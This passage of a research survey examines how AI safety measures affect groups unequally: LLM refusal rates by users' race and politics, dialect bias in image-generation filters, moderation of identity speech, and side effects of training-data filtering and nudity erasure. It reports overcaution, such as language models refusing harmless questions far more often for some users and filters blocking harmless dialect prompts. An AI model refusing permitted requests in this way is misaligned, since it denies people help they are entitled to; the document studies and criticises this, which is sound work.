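Llama 3.1 8B, the oldest of these models, had the largest racial gap. It refused Indigenous users 43 percent of the time and users of all other races 25 to 31 percent of the time. Some of the differences were on topics with no obvious link to the user's race, such as gun control, where it refused 31.6 percent of questions from Indigenous users and 9.7 percent of those from white users. But it refused Indigenous users slightly less often than white users on the topic of Indigenous rights.

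The newer models do not show that pattern. Llama 4 Scout refused white users most often, with Indigenous users close behind at 11.2 percent. Claude Haiku 5.5 also refused white users most often. Several other recent models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, Mistral Large and a larger version of Gemma 3, refused less than 1 percent of the questions overall.

Users' political views often affected refusal rates more than their race did. Llama 4 Scout refused 13.5 percent of questions from users who described themselves as conservative and 3.1 percent of those from liberals. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 25.5 and 16.2 percent, respectively.

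Some of these refusals may be intentional. A developer may want its model to avoid taking sides on abortion, the topic Claude Haiku 5.5 refused most often, at 72 percent. But neutrality does not justify refusing one user and answering another who asks the same question. The study does not show what caused the differences, and it did not include the most capable models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

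Some leading models now refuse very few harmless requests overall. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes the model's over-refusal rate as among the lowest of any recent model. But a low overall rate can hide a much higher rate for a group that few requests are about. If 2 percent of harmless requests are about one group, a model that refuses 1 percent of all harmless requests could be refusing half of the requests about that group.

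## Do safety filters misread prompts written in dialect?

The most detailed evidence on how guardrails treat dialect comes from image generation. *Not Safe for All* (Kim et al., August 2026) compared 27,696 prompts in six varieties of English. One open filter flagged 16 percent of the harmless prompts in standard American English and 44 percent of the same prompts in Chicano English. OpenAI's moderation service flagged almost none in any variety.

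### Where guardrails sit

In an image generator such as Stable Diffusion, a text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt's meaning. The generator then starts from random noise and uses the embedding as a guide to remove some of the noise at each of about 50 steps, until only an image remains. This is called denoising.

Developers can add a guardrail at any stage of image generation. A text filter scores the prompt before generation starts and blocks it if the score is too high. PromptGuard adds a learned set of numbers to the text conditioning, the embedding that guides the generator, to discourage unsafe images. Safe Latent Diffusion pushes the emerging image away from harmful concepts during denoising. Some services also check the finished image and black it out if it looks unsafe. Users know when a text filter has blocked their prompt, but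 PromptGuard changes the image without telling them.

These layers can matter more than the generator. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) sent image services harmless prompts that look risky. DALL·E 3 refused 7.5 percent of the prompts that touched on individuals' privacy when they were sent through OpenAI's API, and 88 percent when they were sent through a ChatGPT page. They did not compare dialects.

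### The same request in six kinds of English

Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 expand 2,400 captions of ordinary photographs (animals, food, homes, people, landscapes and vehicles) into detailed image prompts. They added 2,216 prompts for harmful images. GPT-5.4 then rewrote every prompt in African American English (AAE), Chicano English, colloquial Singapore English, Indian English and Jamaican English. A filter that judges only what a prompt asks for should treat the original and its five rewrites alike.

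They tested three text filters. NSFW-T is an open classifier built on DistilBERT, a small language model. LatentGuard compares a prompt's embedding with those of known harmful concepts. The third was OpenAI's moderation service. The two open filters flagged these shares of the harmless prompts:

| Variety | NSFW-T | LatentGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% | 3.8% |
| African American English | 32.4% | 8.1% |
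| Chicano English | 43.8% | 2.8% |
| Singapore English | 21.3% | 8.6% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 1.3% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 6.5% |

The difference between two of these rates is the gap the filter causes, because without a filter the service would block nothing. With NSFW-T, the gap is 28 points for Chicano English and 17 for AAE. It is close to zero for Indian English and negative for Jamaican English, which differs far more from standard English. LatentGuard flagged Chicano English slightly less often than standard English. A developer therefore can't assume that a filter will treat all dialects fairly because it treats one fairly, or that two filters will make the same mistakes.

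OpenAI's service, the only commercial filter in the audit, flagged at most about six of the 2,400 harmless prompts in any variety. It made the opposite error and detected fewer of the harmful prompts in dialect. Its detection rate was 30.0 percent in standard English, 26.9 percent in AAE and 25.4 percent in Jamaican English. (All three rates are low partly because the harmful prompts include logos and cartoon characters, which the service probably isn't meant to catch.)

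NSFW-T and LatentGuard detected more of the harmful prompts when they were written in African American English (AAE). NSFW-T's detection rate rose from 72 to 88 percent and LatentGuard's from 37 to 52 percent. AAE raised both filters' scores on harmful and harmless prompts alike, which improved detection but also caused more false alarms. That is a fairer description than "over-flagging", which is what Kim and colleagues call LatentGuard's rise, because a filter is supposed to block harmful prompts.

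### Dialect or merely unfamiliar text?

A filter trained mostly on standard English might give a high score to any text that looks unusual. To test this, the researchers added random typos to the standard prompts. They measured distance from the original with CLIP, a model that produces embeddings for both text and images. For each prompt, a search procedure adjusted the number of typos until the misspelt version was as far from the original as the dialect version was. They made five misspelt versions of each prompt, averaged the results and calculated:

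dialect-specific effect = change caused by dialect − change caused by equally distant typos

One harmless prompt asked for a picture of a boy on a skateboard. NSFW-T gave it a score of 0.05 in standard English, 0.04 with typos and 0.92 in AAE. Across all the harmless prompts, the share that each filter flagged changed by this many percentage points:

| Variety | NSFW-T: dialect | NSFW-T: typos | LatentGuard: dialect | LatentGuard: typos |
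|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | +16.8 | 0.0 | +4.3 | +3.1 |
| Chicano English | +28.2 | −0.1 | −1.0 | +3.5 |
| Singapore English | +5.7 | +0.4 | +4.8 | +3.4 |
| Indian English | +0.1 | +0.1 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Jamaican English | −7.5 | −0.1 | +2.7 | +5.2 |

Typos had almost no effect on NSFW-T, so its false alarms don't come from a general sensitivity to odd spelling. But typos alone account for roughly 70 percent of LatentGuard's extra false alarms on AAE and Singapore English, and they raised its false alarms more than Jamaican English did. Only NSFW-T shows a large dialect-specific effect on harmless prompts.

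The control has two weaknesses. First, CLIP and NSFW-T use different language models, so two prompts that are equally far from the original by CLIP's measure may not be equally unusual as input to NSFW-T. Second, the rewriting often made prompts more casual, while typos leave the tone unchanged. In the skateboard prompt, "dynamic jump trick" became "doing a sick jump trick and stuff", which many speakers of standard English might say. A Chicano English example begins "lil girl sittin at the dinner table", with no visible influence from Spanish. NSFW-T may have responded partly to informality, which the researchers could have tested with casual versions in standard English.

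### Machine-made dialect

No native speakers wrote or checked the prompts. The researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate them back into standard English, and an automatic evaluator rated 98.5 percent as having the same content as the originals. This is good evidence that the meaning survived, but little evidence that anyone would write such prompts, since a model can easily translate a caricature of a dialect back into standard English.

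Chicano English, the dialect with the largest gap, also had the weakest translations. The harmless Chicano English prompts had an average CLIP similarity of 0.61 to their originals, barely above the 0.56 for two different standard prompts from the same category. After back-translation, the evaluator found the same content in 93 percent of them, the lowest figure for any dialect. However, Stable Diffusion drew similar images from the Chicano English and standard versions, with a similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.65 for images from different prompts in the same category. The Chicano English prompts therefore still described much the same thing, even if the wording had changed a great deal.

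### Why the generator looked nearly neutral

The researchers also ran the prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.4 without a guardrail. They started each standard prompt and its dialect versions from the same random noise, so that only the wording differed, and scored the images for unsafe content with two classifiers. No dialect changed the average score by more than 1.9 points on either classifier's scale. For comparison, images from harmful standard English prompts scored about 8 points higher than images from harmless ones on one scale and 45 points higher on the other.

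One likely reason is that a picture depends mostly on the things mentioned in a prompt, and the dialect versions usually kept the words for those things. In one Jamaican English prompt, "Little girl seated" became "Likkle gyal siddung", but the dining table, the white ceramic plate and the pizza remained. A text filter can react to the changed words even when they don't change the scene.

The generator was neutral only in that dialect did not much change how unsafe its images looked. Kim and colleagues cite another benchmark, DialectGen, in which dialect words made generated images worse. Dialect speakers may therefore get worse images even without a guardrail.

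### PromptGuard and Safe Latent Diffusion

Kim and colleagues then added each of the two guardrails to Stable Diffusion. For every harmless prompt, they used CLIP to measure how well the image matched the standard English wording, with and without the guardrail. If the guardrail lowered the similarity by more than 0.1, they counted the image as over-censored.

| Variety | Over-censored by PromptGuard | Over-censored by Safe Latent Diffusion |
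|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 20.2% | 1.0% |
| African American English | 43.6% | 0.6% |
| Chicano English | 49.8% | 0.4% |
| Singapore English | 42.1% | 0.9% |
| Indian English | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| Jamaican English | 47.2% | 0.7% |

PromptGuard spoiled the images for a larger share of dialect prompts than standard ones, with a gap of 20 to 30 percentage points. The gap persisted at every threshold the researchers tried, though it shrank to 4 to 8 points when they counted only drops in CLIP similarity of more than 0.2. A drop is only a rough sign of censorship, because a blurred image or a different layout can also cause one, though the user may get a worse image in either case.

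It is less clear that dialect itself caused PromptGuard's gap. The gap was almost 20 points even for Indian English, which caused no extra false alarms in either open text filter. The researchers did not repeat the typo test with PromptGuard, so they did not rule out that it works badly on any wording unlike its training examples.

Safe Latent Diffusion treated the dialects almost equally, but it also blocked much less unsafe content. Of the images from standard English prompts that the classifiers rated unsafe without a guardrail, 61 to 85 percent were still rated unsafe with Safe Latent Diffusion, compared with 7 to 14 percent with PromptGuard. The comparison therefore doesn't show that guardrails are fairer when they work during denoising, because a stronger version of Safe Latent Diffusion might treat dialects less equally.

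Kim and colleagues' audit shows that some openly available guardrails work much worse for some dialects. However, the audit used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022, and they could not test the private guardrails of services such as DALL·E and Midjourney. When they retrained a filter of NSFW-T's design on all six varieties, it treated the dialects almost equally, so the problem does not seem inherent in the technology.

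### Filters for African languages

The differences are larger when people write in another language. In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails and general language models in ten African languages, including Hausa, Amharic, Swahili and isiZulu. They used Grok 3 to write scenarios set in particular countries, with two harmless and two harmful prompts for each. One Swahili scenario concerned fake fundraising for refugees in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and one of its harmless prompts was a question about how to register a charity there. Three native speakers labelled each prompt, and reviewers corrected the machine translations.

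Nearly half of the purpose-built guards had an F1 score of 53 percent or less when classifying prompts in the African languages as harmful or harmless. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that are flagged. The score here averages that result with the equivalent one for harmless prompts. Half the prompts were harmless, so random guessing would score about 50 percent. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while the other guards were more likely to flag harmless ones. Commercial language models made far fewer errors of both kinds.

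One current commercial model, Claude Fable 5, did block more harmless material in African languages. Azime and colleagues asked three models to grade other models' replies and counted how often the grading failed or a safety system blocked it. When the original prompt was harmless, this happened to Claude in 12 of 350 English cases (3.4 percent) and 40 of 370 African-language cases (10.8 percent). It never happened to Gemini 3.8 Flash or GPT-5.6 Sol in 823 cases of each kind. The reply being graded may have been objectionable even when the prompt was harmless. The researchers stopped the Claude test early to save money because rejections were so frequent, mostly on harmful prompts.

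Models also sometimes failed to help with harmful requests only because they could not write the language, which Azime and colleagues call "incidental non-assistance". Llama 3.1 8B scored 8 out of 100 for writing quality in African languages and 74 in English. An auditor who counts every unhelpful reply as a refusal would overestimate how cautious the model is.

The researchers also trained a small guard model, with 270 million parameters, on English and African-language examples. It performed about as well as much larger models, but its training and test prompts came from the same process, so it might do less well on messages from real users.

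### Commercial services and speech about identity

Audits of commercial moderation services have looked more at words that name demographic groups than at dialect. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues tested five services and found that they relied heavily on such words. In one set of 400 statements about Jewish people, Google's service labelled 385 as toxic, although only 200 were.

They also replaced words for minority groups with words for the corresponding majority, leaving the rest of each sentence unchanged. This controls for the possibility that test sentences about one group are harder to judge than those about another. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores most consistently. On a scale from 0 to 1, "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24, but "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05. Words for Latino people often lowered the score slightly. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

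Dialect accounted for fewer of these errors. Two of the researchers read 928 false alarms and attributed 1 to 7 percent of each service's errors to dialect. They attributed 6 to 27 percent to neutral sentences that merely mentioned a group. The researchers had not chosen their test data for its dialect, so these shares don't show how often the services wrongly flag people who write in dialect.

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, looked at the kind of text people might ask an AI model to write. As well as online comments, they gave five moderation systems summaries of films and television episodes. They treated a summary as harmless if its age rating allowed viewers of 13 or 14. For each of nine groups, they calculated:

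speech suppression = false positive rate for text about the group / false positive rate for all text

A value above 1 means that the system wrongly flags text about the group more often than average. Values were generally above 1 for every group except straight people and Christians. Even men and white people were affected, so part of the problem may be that any mention of identity raises a text's score. The systems tended to flag text about disability as self-harm and text about non-Christian religions as hate. They wrongly flagged the summaries and other longer texts less often than short comments. Because the measure is a ratio, it doesn't show how many harmless texts a system blocks.

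A developer's choice of moderation service also affects which groups lose out. *Model-Dependent Moderation*, by Fasching and Lelkes, tested seven systems on the same sentences and found that their hate speech classifications often differed. The classifications were more consistent for sentences about race, gender and sexual orientation than for those about class or education, according to a summary from the Annenberg School for Communication. This may be because developers have paid more attention to the groups that researchers study most.

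Jigsaw is now retiring Perspective, and platforms are turning to language models that follow written rules. In principle, a platform could correct such a model by explaining the difference between a slur used as an insult and one that a community has reclaimed. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested this on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by members of the targeted communities. They compared four moderation systems with four general language models, and none agreed reliably with those labels. All eight did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities.

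Some of the disagreement may come from the study's design. The labellers were told to assume that the writer belonged to the group, which a moderation service usually can't know. Three of the moderation systems can't indicate whether a slur is reclaimed, so Chance and Chang counted any warning from them as a judgement that the slur was an insult. For the systems that accept instructions in a prompt, adding explicit definitions changed their stated reasons more than their decisions.

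## What happens to images of women when sexual images are filtered from training data?

Filtering the training data removes images before a generator can learn from them, which makes it harder to undo than a guardrail or the erasure of nudity from a finished generator. In 2022, OpenAI discovered that filtering out sexual and violent images had made one of its models generate fewer images of women, and it published a fairly detailed account of the problem and its fix.

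### The DALL·E 2 filter

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. To build classifiers to filter these images, its staff described each category they wanted to remove and collected a few hundred images that did and didn't belong to it. People then checked images that the current classifier had flagged, most of them harmless, to train it to raise fewer false alarms. To find harmful images that it missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data, noted which harmful images they tended to miss, and searched the whole dataset for similar ones.

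Even after this work, most of the images the filters removed broke no rule. Filtering all but removed women from pictures of "a ceo" in a test that compared two copies of GLIDE, the predecessor of DALL·E 2. The copies were trained with identical settings, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data.

The filters analyzed only the images, but every image had a caption, so OpenAI could count words in the captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14 percent and that of "man" by 6 percent. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would afterward appear about 91 times for every 100 uses of "man".

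That is a modest change for the dataset as a whole and seems too small to explain the near-disappearance of female executives. The filter may have removed a larger share of women from some kinds of picture than from others, or the model may have exaggerated an existing majority of men. OpenAI published no counts of the images the two models generated, so the size of the effect is unclear.

OpenAI suggested two reasons for the unequal loss. The original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may have been biased. A better classifier would fix only the second problem, because even a filter that made no mistakes would remove more images of women than of men if more of the sexual images showed women.

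According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the company had wanted to remove sexual images partly because they could harm women disproportionately, but the resulting loss of women from the images was another kind of harm, "erasure".

### Reweighting the images that remain

OpenAI's correction gives some of the remaining images more influence in training. Its example is a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. Suppose there are 100 photos of each, and a filter removes 75 dogs and 50 cats. A model trained on the rest would probably draw cats about twice as often as dogs. Doubling the training loss on every dog photo has the same effect as showing the model each one twice, which restores the balance.

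With real images, nobody knows in advance which categories the filter has thinned out. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier to estimate whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. For any kind of image, Bayes' rule gives:

P(unfiltered | image) = share in unfiltered data / (share in unfiltered data + share in filtered data)

P(filtered | image) has the same denominator, so it cancels when one is divided by the other:

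weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image) = share in unfiltered data / share in filtered data

If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.8 of coming from the unfiltered data, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Images of that kind are four times as common in the unfiltered data, so counting each survivor four times restores their original share. Applied to the cats and dogs, the formula gives:

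| | Before filtering | After filtering | P(unfiltered) | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 100 | 25 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 37.5 |
| Cats | 100 | 50 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 37.5 |

A dog photo again counts twice as much as a cat photo.

The method works only if the classifier is fairly weak. When a filter removes 5 percent of the data, each remaining image makes up a slightly larger share of the dataset, and the ratio of its old share to its new one is 0.95. A classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would therefore give every remaining image the same weight, which would correct nothing. OpenAI wanted a classifier that could recognize broad categories but not predict whether the filter would remove a particular image, so it used a linear probe, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, on top of a small CLIP model.

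OpenAI then trained the filtered GLIDE model further with these weights, which brought its images much closer to the unfiltered model's. In the weighted captions, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within about 1 percent of their original values, one slightly lower and the other slightly higher. It is unclear which word's frequency was higher, because the post lists the two words in one order and their earlier figures in the opposite order.

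### What the weights could not restore

Reweighting restores the original distribution, including its biases. The unfiltered model had also produced mostly images of men for the prompt "a ceo", and OpenAI treated bias in the original data as a separate problem. OpenAI later added a technique to the DALL·E service for prompts that describe a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". After the change, users in OpenAI's internal evaluation were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

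Reweighting also cannot replace what the missing images contained. Suppose a filter removes most pictures of women swimming. Reweighting can give the other pictures of women more influence, so the model draws women as often as before, but it may still be worse at drawing them in water. OpenAI could not detect such a loss from its word counts. A developer concerned about such losses could instead train the model to meet a performance requirement for each group.

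For DALL·E 3 in 2023, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and relied more on narrow ones for material such as graphic sexualization. It did this partly to reduce the model's bias against drawing women. By default, DALL·E 3 disproportionately drew people who looked white, female and young. The looser filters may have contributed, but much else had changed since DALL·E 2, and the system card doesn't compare models trained with the old and new filters.

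### Women lost to a quality filter

Filters that don't target sexual content can also remove more images of women than of men. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited a quality filter used in DataComp, a benchmark for building image datasets. The filter is meant to discard pairs whose captions don't describe their images. It uses CLIP to compare each image with its caption and keeps the 30 percent of pairs that match best. Developers used the same method to build the LAION datasets, on which Stable Diffusion was trained.

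Hong and colleagues ran the filter on 12.8 million pairs from the web. To see whom it removed, they gave 100,000 of the images to Amazon's face analysis software, which found exactly one face in about 11,000 of them. The software labelled 42.1 percent more of these faces male than female. Among the faces that remained after filtering, the difference was 63.9 percent.

The quality filter reduced the number of women for every 100 men from 70 to 61, a drop of 13 percent. The same ratio fell by about 9 percent in OpenAI's captions. The comparison is rough, since one study counted faces and the other counted words, but it suggests that a quality filter can skew a dataset at least as much as a filter for sexual images. An auditor who finds too few women in a generator's output therefore can't assume that safety work is the cause.

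The effect also depended on age. The filter removed a larger share of male faces than female faces among those the software judged to be under 20, and a larger share of female faces above that age.

Hong and colleagues argue that the filter tends to remove images of groups that are already scarce, which they call "exclusion amplification". Their results on race only partly fit this. When they sorted the faces using CLIP's own embeddings, two thirds fell into the white group, yet the filter kept a smaller share of those images than of images in the Black or Latino groups. It removed images in the Asian group at the highest rate.

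The filter also kept a smaller share of pairs whose captions contained words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" than of pairs with other identity words. Dodge and colleagues found a similar pattern in C4's blocklist, but CLIP has no list of banned words. Pornography may partly explain the difference. Hong and colleagues found 211 sexually explicit captions in a subsample, and only 11 of them (5 percent) passed the filter, compared with 30 percent of pairs overall. If captions with "lesbian" or "gay" are more often pornographic, as many of the web pages removed from C4 were, their pass rate would be lower for that reason alone.

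Hong and colleagues don't claim that the filter reacts to identity itself. Pictures of some groups may come more often from websites with careful captions. They didn't train an image generator, and they looked only at data that had already passed DataComp's filters for sexual content, so the audit doesn't show whose images those filters removed.

### Malformed bodies in Stable Diffusion

When filtering makes a model less likely to draw an executive as a woman, it changes the model's default output. Many Stable Diffusion users believe that filtering sexual images caused a worse problem, leaving newer versions unable to draw the human body properly.

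Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2.0 in late 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users it had to choose between preventing images of children and preventing pornographic ones. A model that can generate both could combine them to produce sexual images of children.

Stability AI soon acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. It said pictures of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes had improved. For version 2.1, the company loosened the filter, which reduced false positives, and trained version 2.0 further on the newly filtered data. It reported better anatomy and hands.

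Stability AI's account of Stable Diffusion 2.1 is the strongest evidence that a filter for sexual images damaged a generator's pictures of people, because it comes from the developer and the pictures improved after the developer loosened the filter. But version 2.1 also had more data and more training, either of which could have improved the anatomy in its pictures. Stability AI did not publish how many people the filter removed from the training data or whether more of them were women.

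The evidence about Stable Diffusion 3 is weaker. When the company released the Medium version in June 2024, users posted many pictures of mangled hands and women with upside-down bodies on a Reddit forum. Many of them blamed the removal of adult images, as did Justin Maier, who heads Civitai, a website where people share image models. He had earlier said the same about SDXL, a 2023 version, arguing that a model that hadn't properly learned to draw penises would also draw odd-looking fingers.

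All this was conjecture. 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* reported that Stability AI had filtered explicit images from the training data, but the reporter could not establish that this caused the malformed bodies, and the company did not respond to a request for comment. Some users said they got better results by listing adult terms in the negative prompt, which tells a model what to leave out. If so, the model could draw better bodies than it usually did.

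Stability AI later said in its *License Update* that the worst problems mainly involved body poses and words that were too rare in the training set. It did not mention the filter. A filter can make a pose rare, since a classifier could easily mistake a clothed person lying down for a sexual image, but some poses may have been uncommon in the data from the start.

Stability AI announced Stable Diffusion 3.5 in October 2024 with a picture of a woman lying on grass, a joke about the earlier failures (PetaPixel, *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass*, 2024). The picture shows that the company could fix the problem, but it doesn't show which change fixed it.

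None of these accounts compares pictures of women's bodies with pictures of men's. The best-known failures showed women, but that may be because users asked for women more often. If the filter damaged pictures of men just as much, it made the model worse without creating an induced gap.

### A controlled test of image quality

Testing whether filtering harms an image generator requires training the same model several times and changing only the filtered images. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) did this in *No Safe Dose* with a model of 1.2 billion parameters. They used LlavaGuard, a safety classifier that covers nine kinds of content, including nudity, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It flagged 96,000 of their 7.94 million training images, or 1.2 percent, as unsafe. The researchers removed all the flagged images for one model and repeated them for others, raising the unsafe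 share of the data to as much as 9.6 percent.

They measured safety on 10,000 images, 90% of them generated from prompts meant to produce unsafe images. They measured quality on 30,000 images generated from captions of ordinary photographs, using three automatic scores. FID compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. CLIPscore measures how well an image matches its caption, and ImageReward predicts how much people would like the image; higher is better for both.

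| Unsafe training images | Unsafe generated images | FID | CLIPscore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 28.1 | 0.261 | −1.226 |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 27.9 | 0.260 | −1.191 |
| 5% | 25.5% | 28.0 | 0.261 | −1.189 |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 27.7 | 0.260 | −1.214 |

Filtering made the model safer, with the clearest effect on nudity and sexual content, and average quality hardly changed. This is good evidence that removing unsafe images doesn't always make a generator noticeably worse.

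Friedrich and colleagues report no results by gender, ethnicity or body type, and none of their three scores specifically measures anatomy, so their study provides much less evidence about women or bodies. An average score can also hide a loss for one group. The ImageReward score was 0.035 lower for the fully filtered model than for the one trained on the original data. This difference may well be due to chance, since the model trained on the most unsafe images scored almost as low. But if all of it came from a group shown in 5 percent of the test images, that group's average score would have fallen by 0.7.

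The filtering was also milder than in the earlier cases, removing 1.2 percent of the images compared with roughly 5 percent for DALL·E 2. The researchers did not try to catch every doubtful picture. Another filter might have removed different images, since three other safety classifiers agreed with LlavaGuard on only 62 to 70 percent of a shared sample.

The training images may matter even more. They came largely from other image generators, FLUX and Midjourney, rather than from photographs on the web. Those generators had already learned to draw people from their own data, so the filtered set probably still contained many well-formed bodies. Stability AI's filter, by contrast, had removed many images of people from its dataset.

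The question still matters for current models because Friedrich and colleagues think most major developers filter sexual images out of their training data more thoroughly than other harmful material. Developers seldom publish the side effects. For example, OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes the classifiers that screen prompts and finished images but includes no results on training-data filters or on differences between groups.

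Outside researchers could now run part of the missing test, because Friedrich and colleagues have released their trained models for research. They trained five copies on the filtered data and five on the original data, from different random starting points. Researchers could give all ten the prompt "a ceo", or ask for men and women lying on grass, and check whether the filtered copies differ from the unfiltered ones more than copies trained on the same data differ from each other.

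## Does erasing nudity from an image generator change whom it can depict?

Developers can reduce nudity by filtering the training data, but this requires retraining the model and may not be enough. In *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) report that Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was trained on filtered data, still showed 485 exposed body parts in a test of 4,703 images, compared with 646 for version 1.4. Concept erasure instead edits the already trained model.

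Most erasure methods remove female nudity more thoroughly than male nudity, and they often hide parts of the body that aren't sexual. Weak evidence suggests that they also change who appears by default. The main studies don't show that erasure makes a generator worse at drawing women, or any other group, when a user asks for them, mostly because they didn't test this.

### How ESD and UCE work

ESD, introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), trains a generator to steer away from a concept, using the generator's own predictions as a guide. At each step of denoising, a generator predicts which part of the current image is noise. ESD keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy. The frozen copy makes two predictions for the same noisy image, e₀ with an empty prompt and e₁ with the prompt "nudity". The difference between them is what the word "nudity"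 contributes. ESD then trains the second copy to respond to "nudity" with the opposite contribution:

target = e₀ − η × (e₁ − e₀)

The number η sets the strength. If the frozen copy predicts 0.2 for one value without the word and 0.5 with it, and η is 1, the target is −0.1. The training loss is the squared difference between the second copy's prediction and this target, averaged over many images and steps.

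*FlowErase-RL* (2026), which uses ESD for comparison, describes two versions of it. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, which connect the prompt to the image, and suits narrow targets such as an artist's style. ESD-u changes the other layers and suits concepts such as nudity that the developer wants to remove regardless of the prompt. ESD's loss has no term to protect other concepts, which *CRCE* (2025) calls a key limitation.

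UCE (unified concept editing) does have such a term. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculate new cross-attention weights directly, without training. In each of these layers, one matrix turns a word's embedding into a key, which determines the parts of the image that the word affects. Another turns it into a value, which determines what the word adds there. For each matrix, UCE looks for the new version W that minimises:

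sum over erased concepts of ‖W c − W₀ c\*‖² + sum over preserved concepts of ‖W p − W₀ p‖²

W₀ is the original matrix, c is the embedding of a concept to erase, c\* is the embedding of its replacement, and p is the embedding of a concept to preserve. For nudity, the replacement is an empty prompt, so the first sum makes the word "nudity" act like an empty prompt. The second sum keeps the preserved concepts working as before. Because both sums consist of squared distances, a single matrix formula gives the best W. Gong and colleagues timed the edit at 1.2 seconds, compared with about an hour for ESD.

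Gandikota and colleagues compared the side effects of UCE and ESD-u by erasing ten objects, one at a time, without listing any concepts to preserve. They checked how often a classifier recognised the other nine objects in the model's images. The rate was 78.2 percent for the original model, 79.8 percent after UCE and 63.2 percent after ESD-u. But ESD-u reduced the number of nude images more, by 64 percent compared with 49 percent for UCE.

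Researchers still use both methods for comparison, for example in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026).

### Female and male nudity

Gong and colleagues' method, RECE, repeats the UCE edit several times. After each edit, it calculates which embedding would best bring nudity back, and erases that too. They compared RECE with other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using prompts from I2P, a collection of real users' prompts that often lead to inappropriate images. The NudeNet detector counted exposed breasts, genitals and men's bare chests.

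| Method | Female parts detected | Male parts detected | Reduction, female | Reduction, male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 204 | 56 | | |
| ESD-u | 15 | 13 | 93% | 77% |
| UCE | 37 | 27 | 82% | 52% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 77 | 37 | 62% | 34% |
| Concept ablation | 7 | 19 | 97% | 66% |
| RECE | 8 | 10 | 96% | 82% |
| Selective amnesia | 48 | 4 | 76% | 93% |

Every method except selective amnesia removed a larger share of female nudity than of male nudity. Gong and colleagues attributed this to what the original model draws when prompted with "nudity", the word they were erasing. In 60 images generated from that prompt, the detector found 89 female body parts and one male one, so the methods were mostly erasing female nudity.

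Most of the male parts in the table are bare chests (46 of the original 56), which a developer may not want to remove. But the counts for genitals alone, though small, suggest that bare chests don't explain the whole difference. UCE reduced detections of female genitals from 21 to 6 and of male genitals only from 10 to 8. Concept ablation reduced the female count from 21 to 1 and left the male count at 10.

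This is a difference in how well the methods removed harmful content, and women may benefit from it, since the model produces fewer sexual images of them. The same edit would be a loss for women if it also damaged pictures of them clothed, which could happen if the model's representations of nudity and of women overlap. Gong and colleagues didn't test for this. They measured the quality of ordinary images only as an average over 30,000 captions.

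### When the whole body counts as nudity

Erasure can also remove too much of the body. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and calculated:

score = reduction in breasts, genitals and buttocks − reduction in feet, armpits and bellies

A high score means that a method removes sexual parts of the body more thoroughly than other parts. The medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion scored highest, at 12.0 percentage points. ESD-u scored −0.3, so it removed both kinds of body part about equally. SalUn scored lowest, at −6.4, because it removed feet, armpits and bellies more thoroughly than breasts and genitals.

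SalUn uses unsafe images to find the weights most involved in drawing nudity, then trains the model to connect the concept of nudity with safe images. Chen and colleagues say its score is low because the model learns from the unsafe images to associate the entire human body with nudity.

SalUn may have damaged the model's ability to draw bodies, but the score can't establish that. Drawing a coat on a nude figure is a reasonable way to remove nudity, and it also hides the belly and armpits. To test for damage, researchers would need to ask the model for harmless pictures that show bare body parts, such as a swimmer or someone trying on sandals. Chen and colleagues also didn't report the score separately for women and men.

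Some tests reward methods for covering the body. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) counts exposed feet, armpits, bellies and male chests as nudity, so a method that stopped a model from drawing bare feet would score better. *VisualErase* (2026) found that NudeNet often flagged images that were censored or not explicit, and used a newer classifier to look for recognisable explicit nudity instead.

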